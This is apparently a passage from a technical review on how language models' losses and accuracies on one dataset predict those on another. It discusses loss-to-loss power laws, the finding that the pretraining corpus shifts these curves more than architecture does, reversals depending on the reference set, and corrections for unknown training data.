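This closely resembles the results for zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP and has the same weakness, because SQuAD is in-distribution only for the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the length and style of SQuAD's answers, which can raise its F1 on SQuAD without improving its reading comprehension. The comparison of architectures has a related weakness because, as Awadalla and colleagues acknowledge, the families they compared did not share a pretraining corpus.

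The averages also hide differences between datasets. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, only two of the zero-shot and in-context models, both large, had an advantage. On DROP, fine-tuned models' scores rose quickly only after the models passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD, so a single straight line does not fit. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), studies with another text benchmark, BOSS, have found linear, piecewise linear and V-shaped relations.

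*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids uncertainty about whether a model has already seen the test material by using formal languages, which are sets of strings generated by an artificial grammar. A model learned one language by fine-tuning or from examples in the prompt (in-context learning), then was tested on five others at increasing distances from it. Both methods did about equally well on the new languages, and did well only on the nearest. On natural-language datasets, the two methods did not perform equally out of distribution, but the study found contamination (test material in the training data) and a poor separation between ID and OOD tasks in those datasets. An advantage for in-context learning on ordinary text may therefore partly reflect text already in the model's training data.

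### Predicting one loss from another

Recent studies of language models often compare losses instead of accuracies. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the average of −ln(probability of the token that follows). If the model gives the right token a probability of 25%, the loss for that token is ln 4, or 1.39. A lower loss is better. Any held-out text can serve as a test set without being labeled.

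A loss-to-loss relation predicts a model's loss on one dataset from its loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six corpora, 88 on each, and found that a shifted power law fits well:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets. E_x and E_y are the losses that would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited data from the same training corpus. K and κ are the two numbers that the fit supplies. Taking logarithms gives

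ln(L_y − E_y) ≈ ln K + κ · ln(L_x − E_x),

which is again a straight line, on a different scale from the logit line for accuracies.

With invented values of K = 1.2, κ = 0.9, E_x = 2 and E_y = 2.5, a model with a loss of 3.0 on the first dataset has a predicted loss of 3.70 on the second. If the first loss falls to 2.5, the prediction falls to 3.14. A model whose loss is below the prediction does better than expected, so robust models fall below the curve on these plots.

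The fitted curves already suggested that the training corpus matters. For models trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text, each further improvement on FineWeb brought a smaller improvement on program code. Even at the far end of the extrapolated curves, loss on another corpus could remain substantially higher than if the model had been trained on that corpus. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one training recipe, so they could not compare the effect of the corpus with the effect of changing either of these.

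### Which choices move the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *LLMs on the Line*. Several of them had worked on the study that pruned CLIP's training data. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They trained their own models on three corpora: FineWeb-Edu, C4 and a version of The Pile without copyrighted material. They also used existing models with up to 20 billion parameters.

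To obtain each curve, they

1. collected 200 to 800 checkpoints from models of several sizes, with different random seeds;
2. measured each checkpoint's loss on held-out text and on nine question-answering and reasoning tasks, where the loss covers only the correct answer;
3. estimated E_x and E_y by fitting, for each dataset, how loss falls as the numbers of parameters and training tokens grow;
4. fitted K and κ.

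They then changed one factor, trained new models, and checked whether these fell on the original curve. To compare models that split text into tokens differently, they converted losses to bits per byte of text. The last column gives the area between the original curve and the new one over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte.

| Factor | Variations | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | 0.22 |
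| Architecture | Transformers such as Llama, and Mamba, a state-space model | 0.02 |
| Model size | Different depths and widths | 0.02 |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimiser settings | Learning rate, its schedule, and weight decay | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | 0.01 |

Dividing these areas by the width of the interval gives an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte for a change of corpus and about 0.01 for any other change. The areas are a rough summary because the interval includes losses near zero, which no model could reach on ordinary text. Even so, a tenfold difference is hard to attribute to the choice of interval.

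Some existing models with a different tokenizer were an exception to the result for tokenizers. They were clearly off the curve, perhaps because they use the same weights to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. Even a small change to the data, removing duplicates from The Pile, moved the curve slightly but visibly.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also list the losses of individual models after about 8 billion training tokens. The next table gives the per-token losses of models with about 420 million parameters.

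| Model and training corpus | C4 | The Pile | FineWeb-Edu | RefinedWeb | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, C4 | 3.17 | 4.05 | 3.29 | 3.82 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.17 | 4.13 | 3.31 | 3.85 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| Llama, The Pile | 3.71 | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.77 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| Mamba, The Pile | 3.70 | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.76 | 3.23 | 4.51 |

Architecture has little effect on the average trend, but it can matter for a particular task. Llama and Mamba work very differently inside, yet Llama and Mamba models trained on the same corpus have nearly equal losses on all four text collections. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, however, the losses of the two C4 models differ by 0.29. Two models trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same loss on that corpus, but on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Mamba's loss is 5.27 and Llama's is 5.73.

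### The reversal in text

The same figures show the contradiction that Shi and colleagues found in images. RefinedWeb, a web corpus that neither Llama model trained on, can serve as the OOD test set. The C4 model's loss on it is 3.82 and the Pile model's is 3.77. With C4 as the reference, the Pile model looks more robust, because it is much worse on C4 but slightly better on RefinedWeb. With The Pile as the reference, the C4 model looks more robust, because its loss is 1.30 higher on The Pile but only 0.05 higher on RefinedWeb.

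A curve fitted to models trained on one corpus is therefore not a neutral baseline for models trained on another. The omitted variable is again performance on the other training distribution. Mayilvahanan and colleagues plot FineWeb-Edu loss on the horizontal axis for all models and report that this choice does not affect their results. When they use C4 loss instead, the curves for different corpora are still separate. This supports their conclusion that the data determines the curve, but it does not show which corpus produces more robust models.

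The C4 and Pile models have nearly equal losses on a third reference set, FineWeb-Edu, which neither trained on. At equal loss, the C4 models do better on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a plausible continuation of a text, and the Pile models do better on MMLU. Which corpus is better still depends on the test, as it did with the web sources for CLIP.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found such a reversal across whole groups of models. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large corpus, using either text from C4 or code in 100 programming languages as the reference set.

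| Task | Reference set | Corpus that looks better |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | C4 text | Neither |
| HellaSwag | Program code | C4 |
| CoQA, questions asked in a conversation | C4 text | RedPajama |
| CoQA, questions asked in a conversation | Program code | C4 |

RedPajama includes program code, which C4 largely lacks. That probably gives the RedPajama models a low loss on code, which raises the performance the baseline predicts for them on tasks that have little to do with code.

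Shi and colleagues' correction would be easier to apply to text in one respect, because measuring loss requires no labelled test set. An evaluator could predict task loss from C4 loss and Pile loss together, though neither Mayilvahanan and colleagues nor Lourie and colleagues fit such a baseline. But web corpora overlap, so the evaluator would have to remove each corpus's held-out pages from all the others.

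### From loss to correct answers

A model's loss on the correct answer can fall without the model getting more questions right. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 5% and a wrong one 10%. If further training doubles both, the loss falls by 0.69, but the model still chooses the wrong answer. In *LLMs on the Line*, a Mamba model followed the fitted curve on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, without ever scoring above chance.

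This helps explain why Lourie and colleagues found much less regularity. They re-examined 46 tasks using measures such as accuracy, and found that performance had a smooth, predictable relation with loss in only 18 of them. In the others, the relation was noisy, flat, non-monotonic or reversed, or it showed a sudden jump. Experimental details could also change the pattern. One test of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one study and a non-monotonic one in another, which used fewer answer choices.

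Later work mostly supports a single curve when the training data is similar, but finds exceptions for certain skills. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of several sizes, trained with different strategies for expanding the data, fall on one curve. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and found a tight relation between pretraining loss and task error on most kinds of task, regardless of the share of weights in use. But *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that this share strongly affected errors in mathematical reasoning among models with the same pretraining loss. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compared architectural choices and found that loss did not track the ability to use long texts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues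 did not test either kind of design, so their advice to choose architectures freely for efficiency is too broad for mathematical reasoning and the use of long texts.

### When the training data is unknown

Developers often do not disclose what their language models were trained on, which leaves no way to draw an ID test set. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) estimates the mix of training data by classifying the text that a model generates freely. When checked on models with three known corpora, the estimate tracked the share of web text best and the share of books worst. Such an estimate could help researchers choose which kinds of text to include in a reference set, but it cannot identify the documents that a model has seen.

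Another option is to measure every model's loss on the same reference text. *SuperValid* (2026) uses one validation set divided into six domains, and loss on each domain predicts benchmark results across open model families. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) found that loss on a set of tasks correlated strongly with accuracy on other tasks, while average loss on the pretraining domains correlated much less. Both papers found good predictors, but the over-control objection applies to them, because the more closely the reference text resembles the benchmark, the less we can learn from a model's distance from the prediction about how it handles unfamiliar data.

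Another correction, "train-before-test", changes the models instead of the baseline. It trains every model on the task before the evaluation, so that earlier exposure counts for less. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to do this without a training set for the task. Model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, then agreed much more closely than before. The method evens out familiarity with the task, but the models still differ in everything else they learned from their pretraining data.

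Researchers often report the raw drop in accuracy without any such control. *ThinkBench* (2025) reports the drop between reasoning problems and newly constructed variants of them, and attributes it partly to models having seen the originals. If so, a model that had memorised more of the originals would show a larger drop even if it reasoned equally well on new problems.

Claims about multimodal models have a similar problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that vision-language models take 14 of the top 15 places for raw OOD accuracy on images. The best reaches 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best self-supervised model with large-scale pretraining. The paper concludes that language probably contributes, since dataset size alone does not explain the lead. But datasets of similar size can contain very different images, and when Fang and colleagues held the images fixed, training with captions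 did not consistently improve robustness.
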